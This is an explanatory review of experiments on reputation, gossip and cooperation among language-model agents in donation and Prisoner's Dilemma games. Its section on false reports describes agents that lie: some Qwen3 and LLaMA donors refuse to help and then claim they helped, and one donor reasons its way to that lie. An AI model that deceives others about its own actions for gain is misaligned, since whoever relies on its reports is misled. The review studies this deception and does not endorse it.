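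Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that always cooperate with partners whose reputation is 1 and always defect against the rest. Unlike altruists, these agents punish. Cooperation changed little until they made up 20% of the population, then rose suddenly.

A selfish learner would have reason to cooperate at roughly that threshold. Suppose the other learners all defect, so only the seeds reward a good reputation. With two seeds among ten agents, a learner's next partner is a seed two times in nine. If a learner loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 5 from a partner's help, a good reputation brings it 5 × 2/9, or about 1.1 points, in the next round, slightly more than it lost. With one seed, it brings only 0.56. Seeding 20% of the population can therefore make cooperation worthwhile for selfish learners without making them kinder, and once some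 of them respond, the rest gain more by cooperating.

The seeds also gave the labels a meaning. An agent that begins with no knowledge has no reason to treat 1 as better than 0, so a population could just as well cooperate with partners labelled 0 and defect against those labelled 1. Learners can split between these two conventions and work against each other when there are no seeds, but the learners in seeded populations mostly adopted the seeds' strategy. They did not become unconditional cooperators, because Stern Judging gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a defector.

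Language models already know what "good" and "trustworthy" mean, so RepuNet's altruists don't have to teach them. This could be important, because the learners did much worse when they had to assign reputations themselves. With half the population seeded, as in RepuNet, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. It rose to 80% when Anastassacos and colleagues also rewarded agents for strategies that would do well against copies of themselves. RepuNet's agents also assign reputations themselves, and they reached 93% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of that difference probably comes from what the language model learned in training about reputations and how decent people behave.

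The position of seeded altruists in a network can matter as well as their number. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learning agent called COOPER, placed at the hub of a network in which a few agents have many links and most have few. COOPER cooperates often enough to earn a good reputation, which spreads through gossip. The experimenters gave the other agents a strategy of cooperating with partners whose reputation passes a threshold, so they begin to cooperate with COOPER and then with each other. The result depends on that strategy, but it suggests that a few well-connected altruists might be enough to spread cooperation in RepuNet, where agents with good reputations tend to gather links.

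### Varying the share of altruists

The missing experiment would vary the share of altruists in the population. Researchers would run both RepuNet and the comparison condition with zero, two, four, six, eight and ten altruists among twenty agents. Five runs of each would make sixty runs per scenario. Ren and colleagues have published their code, with a separate file for each game, so another group could start from there. Researchers should report results separately for selfish agents and altruists, and include how often each agent plays, so that the isolation of defectors doesn't inflate the average.

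By a rough calculation, a purely selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma should exploit an altruist only if it expects to meet, on average, fewer than one altruist before its reputation recovers. This assumes that altruists cooperate only with partners who have a good reputation, that all the other selfish agents defect, and that defecting against defectors does an agent's reputation no harm. An agent that exploits an altruist gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. While its reputation is bad, it gets 1 point instead of 3 each time it meets an altruist, a loss of 2.

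| Altruists among 20 agents | Chance that a selfish agent's next partner is an altruist | How long a bad reputation must last to deter exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | About 2 rounds |
| 6 | 32% | About 3 rounds |
| 4 | 21% | About 5 rounds |
| 2 | 11% | About 10 rounds |
| 0 | 0% | No length is enough |

The figures assume random matching, no discounting of later rounds and altruists who all know the agent's reputation. With ten altruists, then, a selfish agent has good reason to behave well even if no other selfish agent ever does, so RepuNet's actual composition favours cooperation. With no altruists, selfish agents have to reward each other, and Zhu and colleagues want to know whether they manage to start.

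If cooperation with RepuNet stayed near 93% with no altruists, the objection to seeding would fail. If it collapsed with none but recovered with two or four, the altruists would probably be getting cooperation started, as the seeds did for the reinforcement learners. If it rose steadily with the number of altruists while the selfish agents kept defecting, RepuNet would mainly be helping kind agents find each other. Researchers could also start a population of twenty selfish agents with good reputations written into their databases. If that sustained cooperation, the altruists would contribute by creating good first impressions, and they wouldn't need to stay in the population.

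The closest existing experiment varies the mix of altruistic and selfish agents but has no reputation system. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents harvest a shared stock of fish that grew back slowly or quickly. Agents could punish one another at a cost, learn from more successful peers and vote on a common rule. Each agent began with a belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The groups were all altruistic, all selfish or half and half, and the experimenters measured how long each group lasted before the stock ran out or an agent starved.

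The choice of model affected survival more than the share of altruists did. When fish grew back quickly, differences between the seven models explained 28% of the variation in survival, and the share of altruists explained 2%. When fish grew back slowly, altruistic groups lasted longer on the larger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but groups on the smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. Altruism sometimes did harm when fish were plentiful, because some altruistic groups on smaller models caught too little and starved.

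These results are a reason to repeat the sweep on several models, since the effect of a selfish or altruistic instruction may depend on which model receives it. They don't settle how RepuNet would behave with fewer altruists, because Gupta and colleagues gave agents a starting belief that they could revise, whereas RepuNet's prompts repeatedly refer to a fixed profile. Surviving in a fishery also takes good judgement, not just restraint.

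GPT-4o mini, the model behind RepuNet's main results, is a poor choice for the all-selfish end of the sweep. In the endless donation game run by Zhu and colleagues, it cooperated 36% of the time without gossip, when helping could bring the donor no return, and 99% of the time with gossip. A population on this model can evidently reach almost full cooperation without any altruistic profiles, at least in that game. But an agent that helps a third of the time without any return can have some of the effect of an altruist even if its profile is selfish, so twenty selfish profiles on GPT-4o mini would still be a partly seeded population. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini never cooperated in the same game without gossip, so it is better for testing whether selfish agents can start cooperating by themselves.

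## Supplying agents with records of past behaviour

RepuNet's agents had to form their own opinions of one another, whereas Vallinder and Hughes's program writes a true record of earlier gifts into each donor's prompt. No agent has an altruistic profile, so any generosity must come from the model, the prompts or the strategies that agents inherit. This early experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Some of its societies became far more generous over ten generations, but it is unclear how much the records contributed, because every society had them.

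### The game and its generations

Twelve agents running on the same model each start with 10 units. The agents are prompted to finish with as many units as possible and told that the best-performing half will survive. Each agent thinks briefly about the game and writes a one-sentence strategy. The agents then play 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. Donors can give any amount, and recipients receive double that amount.

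After the game, the six richest agents go on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into their own strategies. Agents who receive in the last round have an unfair advantage, so each generation plays the game twice, and every agent receives in the last round of one game. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations for each model.

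In a whole game as the paper describes it, every agent must face a previous partner at least once, although the paper states that this never happens. Because roles alternate, agents who donate in odd rounds only meet agents who donate in even rounds. Each agent therefore has six possible partners for 12 rounds, and must meet one of them again by round 7. This probably makes little difference, since the donor's prompt contains no log of its own past encounters, so the donor can't remember who helped it and repay them.

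### What the donor sees

The record is a chain of up to three gifts, as in agent 2_4's prompt. A donor that meets A in round 4 sees what share of its holdings A gave to B in round 3, what share B gave to C in round 2, and what share C gave in round 1.

The earlier gifts can help the donor judge whether A had reason to be stingy, but the donor sees only one gift from each agent and never learns what A did in round 1. Vallinder and Hughes considered supplying the full history, but the models they tried seemed unable to use that much information.

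### From 10 units to 30,720

The largest possible average is 30,720 units, reached if every donor gives away everything. In round 1, each donor gives 10 units and is left with none, while its recipient goes from 10 to 30, so the average is 15. In round 2, the agents holding 30 give it all away and their recipients get 60, so the average is 30. The average doubles in every later round, reaching 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720 after 12 rounds.

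Because gifts compound, small differences in generosity produce large differences in wealth. The table shows the average holding if every donor gives the same share in every round.

| Share given in each round | Average holding after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | About 3,480 |
| 80% | About 5,410 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Claude's societies grew richer over the generations, Gemini's barely changed on average, and GPT-4o's declined from a low start. In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with both researchers, the host put Claude's final averages at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units and Gemini's at a couple of hundred. GPT-4o's stayed in the tens. By the table's arithmetic, Claude's agents gave about 75% to 80% of their resources and Gemini's a little over 40%, so Claude's societies ended up around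 twenty times as rich by giving less than twice as much.

### Sensitivity to the first generation

Two of Claude's five runs failed, which its average does not show. First-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society will end in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold.

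The first generation's generosity plausibly affects the outcome, since agents that base their gifts on others' gifts will amplify whatever level they start from. But five runs are too few to establish this. Even if initial generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would have the three highest starting averages one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten more Claude societies with the same settings, and comparing those societies' first-generation gifts with their outcomes would be a better test.

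A generous start doesn't seem to be enough to make cooperation grow, at least for other models. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder describes giving every GPT-4o agent a personality chosen to favour cooperation. The agents cooperated far more than before, but their cooperation didn't increase from one generation to the next.

### Did giving pay?

One Claude agent in the tenth generation had a strategy detailed enough to work out whether its partners benefited from being generous. It gives 62% in the first round. After that, it takes a weighted average of the gifts in the chain, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own last gift, 19% on the gift before it and 5% on the earliest. It then adds 19 percentage points and gives the result, up to a maximum of 89%.

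Suppose an agent holds 100 units, and its next donor uses this strategy and also holds 100. If the agent gives 10 units more, its recorded gift rises by 10 percentage points. The next donor then gives 7.6 units more, and the agent receives 15.2 more. Each unit given returns about 1.52 units, so a selfish agent should give. In a growing society, the next donor is usually richer than the agent was when it gave, which raises the return further.

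When agents are equally rich, an agent gains by giving only if the next donor puts more than 50% of the weight on that agent's last gift. Vallinder and Hughes publish three Claude strategies from the first generation, all of which weight the three gifts they consider equally. Under those strategies, an agent gets back about 0.67 units for each unit it gives. The three strategies they publish from the tenth generation put 76%, 85% and 90% of the weight on the recipient's last gift, so an agent gets back 1.52 to 1.80 units. These few examples suggest that agents came to gain from giving as the strategies evolved.

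The strategy deters complete free-riding but rewards agents who give somewhat less than their neighbours. If everyone else gives 89%, an agent that gives 64% still has a good enough record to receive the maximum. By a rough calculation that ignores the strategy's smaller adjustments, this agent would finish about a fifth richer than the others. An agent that gave nothing would receive 25% of each donor's holdings and finish with a little over half as much as the others.

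Selection complicates the calculation, because only the richest half survive and a gift makes a rival richer. An agent that gives one more unit and gets 1.52 back gains 0.52. Its recipient gains 2, and the donor who later rewards the agent loses 0.76, so the other eleven agents gain an average of 0.11. The agent gains more than that average but 1.48 units less than the recipient. If the two are competing for sixth place, the gift could get the agent eliminated. This risk would be much smaller in a large population, where an agent's recipient is rarely its closest rival.

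### Selection or revision?

Selection can't easily explain how the increase began. If giving one unit in the first generation brought back less than one unit, the stingier agents should have survived. Even allowing for growth, a unit given under the early strategies would have returned only about 0.9 units in a society where everyone gives half.

Vallinder and Hughes looked for signs of selection in the best run of each model. Selection favoured the more generous agents in six of ten generations in Claude's run and in two in GPT-4o's. Six of ten is close to chance, and they describe the effect as quite weak.

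The paper also considers a bias in how new agents revise the strategies they inherit. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. These revisions could raise or lower giving regardless of which agents survived. The extra 19 percentage points in the tenth-generation Claude strategy are an obvious example. When everyone follows this strategy, gifts rise from 62% in round 1 to 81% in round 2 and reach the 89% maximum in round 3, even if nobody thinks about incentives.

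A control in which chance decides who survives can separate the two explanations. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran such a control in a different setting in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, partly in response to this gap. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts solved arithmetic problems. In one condition, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When the program removed and copied agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs this increase wasn't statistically significant.

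In that experiment, rewriting alone may have produced about half of the improvement. Nobody knows the proportion for the donor game. New agents in that game also saw the survivors' scores, so their revisions may have reflected both learning about which strategies score well and a general tendency towards generosity. An experimenter could separate these influences by choosing survivors at random and showing new agents the same strategies with and without scores.

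### Longer records and costly punishment

With the chain shortened to A's last gift, cooperation grew less in Claude's societies and not at all in Gemini's. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer chain may let agents use more complex norms, such as one that excuses justified defection, or may simply give them more information about how generous the population is.

The evidence favours the simpler explanation. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Hughes says that in preliminary tests Claude punished agents about equally whether they had refused a free-rider or had no excuse. The published strategies fit this. Because B's gift carries 19% of the weight, an agent that gave B 30% is treated worse if B was stingy than if B was generous, which is the opposite of excusing it. These agents seem to have treated the chain as three measures of local generosity and given most weight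 to the recipient's own.

The shortest chain tested still contained one gift, so we can't tell how much the agents would have given without any records.

In another version, donors could also punish a recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This seemed to raise Claude's final holdings somewhat, lower Gemini's substantially and make little difference to GPT-4o's. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.65% and Claude's in 0.06%. If those figures cover all five runs, Claude's agents punished only about four times in 7,200 encounters. Punishment that rare can hardly have made them richer. The threat of punishment may have helped, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that the difference could also be chance.

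### What Vallinder and Hughes claimed

Their firmest conclusion is that not all language models can evolve human-like cooperation. One failing model is enough to show this, and GPT-4o failed in all five runs. They also say that the results depend on the prompts, that every society contained copies of a single model, and that models may behave differently in other games.

Their positive claims are less secure. They write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but two of its five societies in the main experiment did not become cooperative. They also attribute the increase to strategic considerations and to norms that reward generous agents. The shift in weight towards the recipient's last gift supports this, but they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out biased revision, and they don't claim to have isolated self-interest as the agents' motive.

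### The objection to centralised access

Zhu and colleagues object that the agents have centralised access to one another's interactions. In most settings, somebody has to observe what an agent did and report it, and others have to remember and believe the report. In the donor game, the experimenter's program does all of this automatically and without error.

In the incentive calculation, if the next donor learns of a gift with probability q, the expected return on each unit falls from 1.52 to 1.52q, so giving stops being worthwhile when q is below about 66%. Under the tenth-generation strategy, giving would therefore still be worthwhile if a quarter of the records went missing, but not if half did. False reports would also weaken the incentive, because a generous agent might get a bad record and a stingy one a good record.

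The objection is about where the result applies. Perfect records are still a sensible first test, since agents that can't use them are unlikely to do better with rumours. A donor's access is also quite restricted, to at most three past gifts. ALIGN's agents have to write the reports themselves, but the program stores and distributes the reports for them in a complete public log.

### The objection that the game is finite

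Zhu and colleagues also object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game that ends. The game ended after 12 rounds, but the agents' prompts mentioned a final round without giving its number. Surviving agents couldn't learn the number from experience either, because the donation prompt restated their strategy but not the length of the previous game.

Zhu and colleagues' proof relies on backward induction from a known last round, so it doesn't cover this experiment. For an agent that doesn't know how many rounds there will be, the value of giving depends on how likely it thinks another round is. With a return of 1.52, giving is worthwhile if the agent puts that chance above about 66%.

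Some agents' strategies did include plans for a long game. One Claude agent intended to raise its gifts every three rounds until round 15 and then reduce them. Another, the one that put 76% of the weight on the recipient's last gift, planned to give 7 percentage points more in the final 14% of rounds, whereas a selfish agent would give less near the end. It could never apply this rule because it didn't know when those rounds would begin.

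A weaker version of the objection still holds. The prompt doesn't state the chance of another round, so we can't say how much a selfish agent should have given, or whether the agents gave more than that.

### Later experiments with newer models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fix that problem by stating an 80% chance of another round. They tested six models or model settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games, among them the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game. They told every agent to maximise its own points, matched it with changing partners and showed it true records from the last three rounds. They also ran the games without records, which Vallinder and Hughes had not done.

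The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

| What agents see | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No records, one round | 7% |
| The partner's own record | 32% |
| The partner's record and those of its earlier partners | 23% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |

Records helped, but much less than playing with the same partner repeatedly. Adding information about earlier partners did not improve results, although the longer chain had helped Claude and Gemini in the donor game. The difference between 32% and 23% is smaller than either of the reported margins (14 and 10 points), so it is weak evidence that the extra information does harm.

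Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as a response to incentives. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. The records seem to have helped agents punish defectors more than reward cooperators. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, although a good record is then worth less.

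This result doesn't directly contradict the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because here the populations mixed different models and agents did not inherit strategies. Inheritance could matter a great deal, since the average payoff under repeated play rose from 59% to 99% when Tewolde and colleagues simulated better-performing models taking over the population. They couldn't run the same analysis for records, so it remains unknown whether selection would also raise payoffs when agents can see each other's past behaviour.

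GPT-4o's behaviour also shows how much a model's willingness to cooperate can depend on the game. It was the least generous of the three models in the donor game, but in *CoopEval* it was the only model that often cooperated without records or repetition, doing so about half the time in most of the games.

The ranking of model families has not held up either. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked newer models to write cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then simulated selection among them in populations of 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative results. When the models had critiqued and revised their strategies, and each type began with a third of the population, cooperative strategies took over in 70% of GPT-5.4 Mini's runs and 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.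 Because partners play each other for 1,000 rounds, the simulation tests selection under direct reciprocity and provides little evidence about the effect of supplying records.

Selection can also destroy cooperation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates cultural evolution with three newer models in three games about shared resources and collective risks. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and welfare collapsed in all three games. Competition between groups partly prevented this in two of the games when the groups had only four members. The study recommends reputational mechanisms for larger groups, but the evidence from *CoopEval* suggests that showing agents an accurate record may not be enough. Wei and colleagues also conclude that current models use reputational information in a rudimentary way and tend to be too forgiving to prevent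 long-run exploitation.

There is also no neutral way to present a record to a language model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that changing how the prompt represents past play significantly changed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An experimenter who supplies a history has to choose whether to use percentages or totals, names or labels, and a list or a summary. The agents may respond to these choices as well as to the behaviour recorded.

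None of these studies repeats the original donor game on newer models. A rerun could add societies with no records and societies whose survivors are picked at random, and vary how the prompt presents the chain. The original runs cost $10.21 each for Claude, $6.90 for GPT-4o and $0.09 for Gemini, so a rerun needn't be expensive.

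## Letting agents report on one another

Vallinder and Hughes's donors could rely on every record they read because the program wrote it. In ALIGN, the recipient writes the record and is the only one who sees what the donor did. When Zhu and colleagues allowed these reports, cooperation in the donation game rose for all eight models they tested. It is harder to say how much the reports themselves contributed, because donors were also warned that a report would follow, and the reports went into a public log more complete than anything Vallinder and Hughes supplied.

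### One round of ALIGN

Suppose an agent named John is the donor and an agent named Kate is the recipient. The rules in John's prompt define self-interest strictly: "your utility function is only your own expected payoff". The prompt also contains John's own history and every message that any recipient has posted so far. It then states that Kate will publish a message about John's choice, "permanently logged and visible to all future agents". After some advice on reasoning about equilibria, the model chooses whether John cooperates.

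The program then shows Kate how much John gave. Kate picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of under 150 words. In one published example, Kate praises John for "excellent cooperation". In another, an agent called Luke chooses criticism after Max refuses, and calls Max's behaviour "harmful". The program adds each message to the log with its author and round. The donor and recipient also each write a reflection on how to earn more, which goes into that agent's private memory.

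Later, when John is a recipient, the new donor can look up what Kate wrote about John. It can also look up what Kate wrote about everyone else, which might help it decide whether to believe her.

Each run has nine agents and 36 pairings, so every agent meets every other agent once and makes only four choices as a donor. According to the prompt, play continues indefinitely, but the program stops when it runs out of new pairs.

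### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues compared ALIGN with a version that has the same donors, memories and reflections but no messages. They also ran both versions on a two-way donation game, in which five agents meet in pairs, choose at the same time and then report on each other. Both games use a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. The table gives the share of cooperative choices, with standard errors in percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1 appears twice because it has an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

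| Model | Donation game, no gossip | Donation game, gossip | Two-way game, no gossip | Two-way game, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner (thinking on) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% ± 8 | 99% ± 1 | 91% ± 9 | 95% ± 5 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% ± 2 | 0% | 95% ± 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat (thinking off) | 0% | 94% ± 2 | 0% | 68% ± 6 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% ± 3 | 0% | 17% ± 11 |
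| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% ± 16 | 0% | 70% ± 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% ± 24 | 0% | 49% ± 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% ± 3 | 60% ± 22 | 5% ± 5 | 23% ± 9 |

Six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip in either game, which makes them much better subjects than GPT-4o mini. No agent has an altruistic profile, so o4-mini's rise from 0% to 98% cooperation is the best evidence in the three main studies that the prospect of a reputation can make agents cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't.

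The averages for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 are less informative than they look. Zhu and colleagues ran each condition with five random seeds, and Qwen3's error of 24 points around an average of 69% is only possible if at least one run had almost no cooperation while others had nearly full cooperation. (The error is slightly too large for five runs with that average, so a run may be missing.) Earnings within each population were also very equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, averaged 0.05 for Qwen3 and 0.08 for Kimi-K2, and it would have been much higher if some agents had exploited others. Whole populations seem to have cooperated or defected together, as we would expect if both outcomes are equilibria and chance determines which one a population reaches.

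LLaMA 4 Maverick's results show the risk of generalising from a single game. Its agents cooperated 94% of the time with gossip in the donation game and 17% in the two-way game. Cooperation is advantageous above the same discount factor in both games, so the incentives can't explain the difference. The prompts for the two-way game use the term "prisoner's dilemma", which could be part of the explanation.

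### The warning and the log

Removing gossip deletes the log from a donor's prompt and replaces the warning with a statement that nobody else will observe the donor's action and that no message will follow.

In the runs on DeepSeek's thinking mode, every donor cooperated, including the first, whose log was empty. Unless recipients lied, no donor in those runs saw a report of a refusal. The agents can't have been using the log to tell good partners from bad ones, because there were no bad ones. They must have been responding to the prospect of a report, to the wording that announced it or, later in the run, to the praise in the log.

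This is consistent with the theory, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. But it means high cooperation in the main comparison is weak evidence that the agents would punish a defector. It also leaves open whether the notice works by changing the agents' calculations or by suggesting that decent behaviour is expected. Experimenters could test this by giving some donors the warning without the log and others the log without the warning. In a third version, the notice could say that recipients will write messages but the program will delete them unread. A donor that cares only about its payoff should then defect.

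For the models that cooperate most, the agents' written justifications favour the first explanation. One o4-mini donor wrote that refusing saves 1 point now but loses donations of about 5 later, which is the calculation a selfish agent should make. By contrast, a Gemini donor defected because it saw "no mechanism for future retaliation or reward", although its prompt had just described one. These justifications are suggestive at best, because a model can write one that had little to do with its choice.

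### Which parts of the system matter

Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. In one version, the prompts explained that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning, while in the other, agents received no explanation. Two further tests kept the written messages, but one removed the reflections and the other let donors publish their own account of what they had done.

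| Model | Written messages | 1 or 0, meaning explained | 1 or 0, not explained | No reflection | Donors also report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 97% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% | 99% | 73% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 100% | 15% |
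| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 56% | 3% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 98% | 71% |

o4-mini cooperated 99% of the time when the prompts explained the digits and 20% of the time when they didn't. In a published example without the explanation, the donor refuses because the signals are "uninterpreted and cannot enforce reciprocity". The recipient then posts a 0, as it would have done if the prompts had explained the code. So agents may use the digits in the obvious way without trusting each other to read them that way, and a donor has reason to earn a good reputation only if it expects later donors to understand it.

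Zhu and colleagues also conclude that digits can't fully replace language, because four models cooperated less with explained digits than with written messages. The evidence is weak, since none of the four drops is much larger than its combined standard error, and the other four models did as well or slightly better with digits. For those models, at least, one agreed bit of information was enough. Newer models can also use a bare label. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters described a partner as cooperative or competitive before a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and the description influenced how much Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated.

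Removing reflection had opposite effects on different models. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating entirely, whereas Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 60% to 98%. Zhu and colleagues take this to show that reflection helps weaker models, but with reflection, Gemini cooperated less than any other model, and it did better without it. If a population can settle into either of two equilibria, making agents think longer could push it towards either one, depending on the argument the model tends to produce.

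### False reports

Recipients can write whatever they like, and some of what they write is false. In one donation game on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Jack refused to help Luke, but Luke chose the praising tone and posted, "Jack cooperated this round! It's fantastic to see such a focus on mutual benefit." In a game on Qwen3, Kate received 5 points from Jack, then publicly condemned Jack for defecting and advised others not to cooperate.

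Neither lie could have earned anything for the agent that told it, so both look more like mistakes than strategy. The prompt may contribute to mistakes like Luke's. In the published template, the recipient reads that the donor "paid a personal cost" to transfer some units, and the program fills in the numbers. After a refusal, the recipient would read that the donor paid a cost of 0 to transfer 0 units, which still sounds a little like a gift.

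Agents can still have an incentive to help when a moderate share of reports are false. Suppose that donors help only recipients whose latest report is good, and that a share ε of reports state the opposite of what happened. Helping then raises an agent's chance of receiving the next donation by 1 − 2ε. That donation is worth 4.95 points after discounting, so helping is worthwhile if 4.95 × (1 − 2ε) is at least 1, which is true as long as no more than about 40% of reports are false. This limit assumes that the benefit is five times the cost. If it were twice the cost, the limit would be about 25%.

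Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents can filter out false messages by checking them against their own experience. In the donation game this can only work indirectly, because no two agents meet twice and so a donor never has first-hand knowledge of its next recipient. But Jack knows that Kate's accusation is false, so he can give less weight to her reports about others. Everyone else has to compare Kate's message with what Jack's other recipients wrote, and he has at most three other recipients in a whole run.

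In the standard game, a wrongly accused donor cannot answer the accusation. The version with donors' own reports lets them do so, but it mostly made things worse. Cooperation fell from 94% to 15% on LLaMA and from 73% to 22% on Kimi-K2. On Qwen3 no donor cooperated, and only 36% of donors' reports were honest, so 64% of the time a donor refused to help and then claimed to have helped. LLaMA's donors were honest even less often, at 15%. This matches their cooperation rate, so if they told the truth whenever they helped, they must have lied about nearly every refusal.

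One Qwen3 donor's written reasoning shows how the extra channel could do this. It predicts that the recipient will report the refusal truthfully but that later donors will be unsure which of two conflicting messages to believe, and concludes that the donor can save 1 point and lie. Zhu and colleagues describe ALIGN as robust to self-reports, and five of the eight models did keep cooperating at least 71% of the time. For the other three, letting donors report on their own actions ended most cooperation. Zhu and colleagues call for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

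### How models judge a refusal

Even when a report is honest, either the reporter or the reader has to judge the behaviour it describes. This is hard when a donor has refused to help a known defector. If later donors treat the refusal as an ordinary defection, nobody has a reason to punish defectors, which is the gap in Zhu and colleagues' proof. It therefore matters which norm a language model applies when judging such refusals.

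*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested this on 21 models. Each of its 43,200 prompts describes a donor who helps or refuses to help a recipient, states whether the model previously considered the recipient good or bad, and asks whether the donor is now good or bad. Almost all the models judged that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but their verdicts on refusing one ranged from mostly bad, as under image scoring, to mostly good, as under Simple Standing.

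The study then simulated populations of 100 players who all followed a given norm and imitated successful strategies. Recipients of help gained five times what the helper gave up. The table shows how often players helped when they all agreed in their opinions of one another.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
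| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most of the models fell between image scoring and Simple Standing, and newer versions within a family tended to be closer to Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, the most successful norm in the table. But when the simulated players formed their opinions privately, Llama's norm produced almost no cooperation, while a norm close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, still supported a moderate amount.

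The reversal happens because agents disagree about one another's reputations. Suppose A thinks C is bad, B thinks C is good, and D refuses to help C. Under Stern Judging, A approves of D and B disapproves, so they now disagree about D as well as C. Image scoring avoids this because it ignores the recipient's reputation. ALIGN's public log should keep such disagreements rare, which favours the norms that excuse justified defection, but a less public version of ALIGN might need a cruder norm.

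Newer models don't necessarily apply better norms. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in three-player games, labelling the actions X and Y to avoid loaded words. Given only the basic facts, both models approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection almost regardless of who the other players were, which is close to image scoring. Extra background shifted their judgements towards punishment, most strongly when both of the other players were bad.

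In these studies, a neutral observer gives the verdict. In ALIGN, the defector who was refused reports the justified refusal, and it has little reason to excuse the donor. Cooperation then depends on later donors checking the defector's own record and discounting the complaint. The main comparison can't show whether they would, because the most cooperative runs contained hardly any refusals. A simple test would be to show a donor two logs that differ only in whether the agent its partner refused had a bad record.

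ALIGN's recipients also read the log before they write, which could affect their verdicts. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had six models rate identical answers with and without other agents' responses. Some models gave higher scores when they saw the responses, and others gave lower ones. If judgements of conduct work similarly, an early run of praise or criticism could influence later reports of the same behaviour.

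### How decentralised is ALIGN?

Zhu and colleagues describe their agents as fully decentralised. The agents do make separate decisions, and no central observer assigns reputations. But the program still does much of what a central authority would do:

- It requires every recipient to post a message and charges nothing for it.
- It delivers every message to every agent, unaltered, and never deletes one.
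- It attaches the correct names, so nobody can impersonate another agent or escape a bad report by adopting a new name.

ALIGN's donors have a larger central record to consult than Vallinder and Hughes's donors, who saw at most three past gifts. The last donor in an ALIGN run can read all 35 earlier messages. Unlike the gift records, these messages may be false, but the archive keeps every one exactly as it was sent.

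The log would also grow quickly. If each pair in a group of 100 agents met once, it would contain 4,950 messages and up to about 740,000 words. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose storing the log outside the prompt and retrieving only the messages about the current partner.

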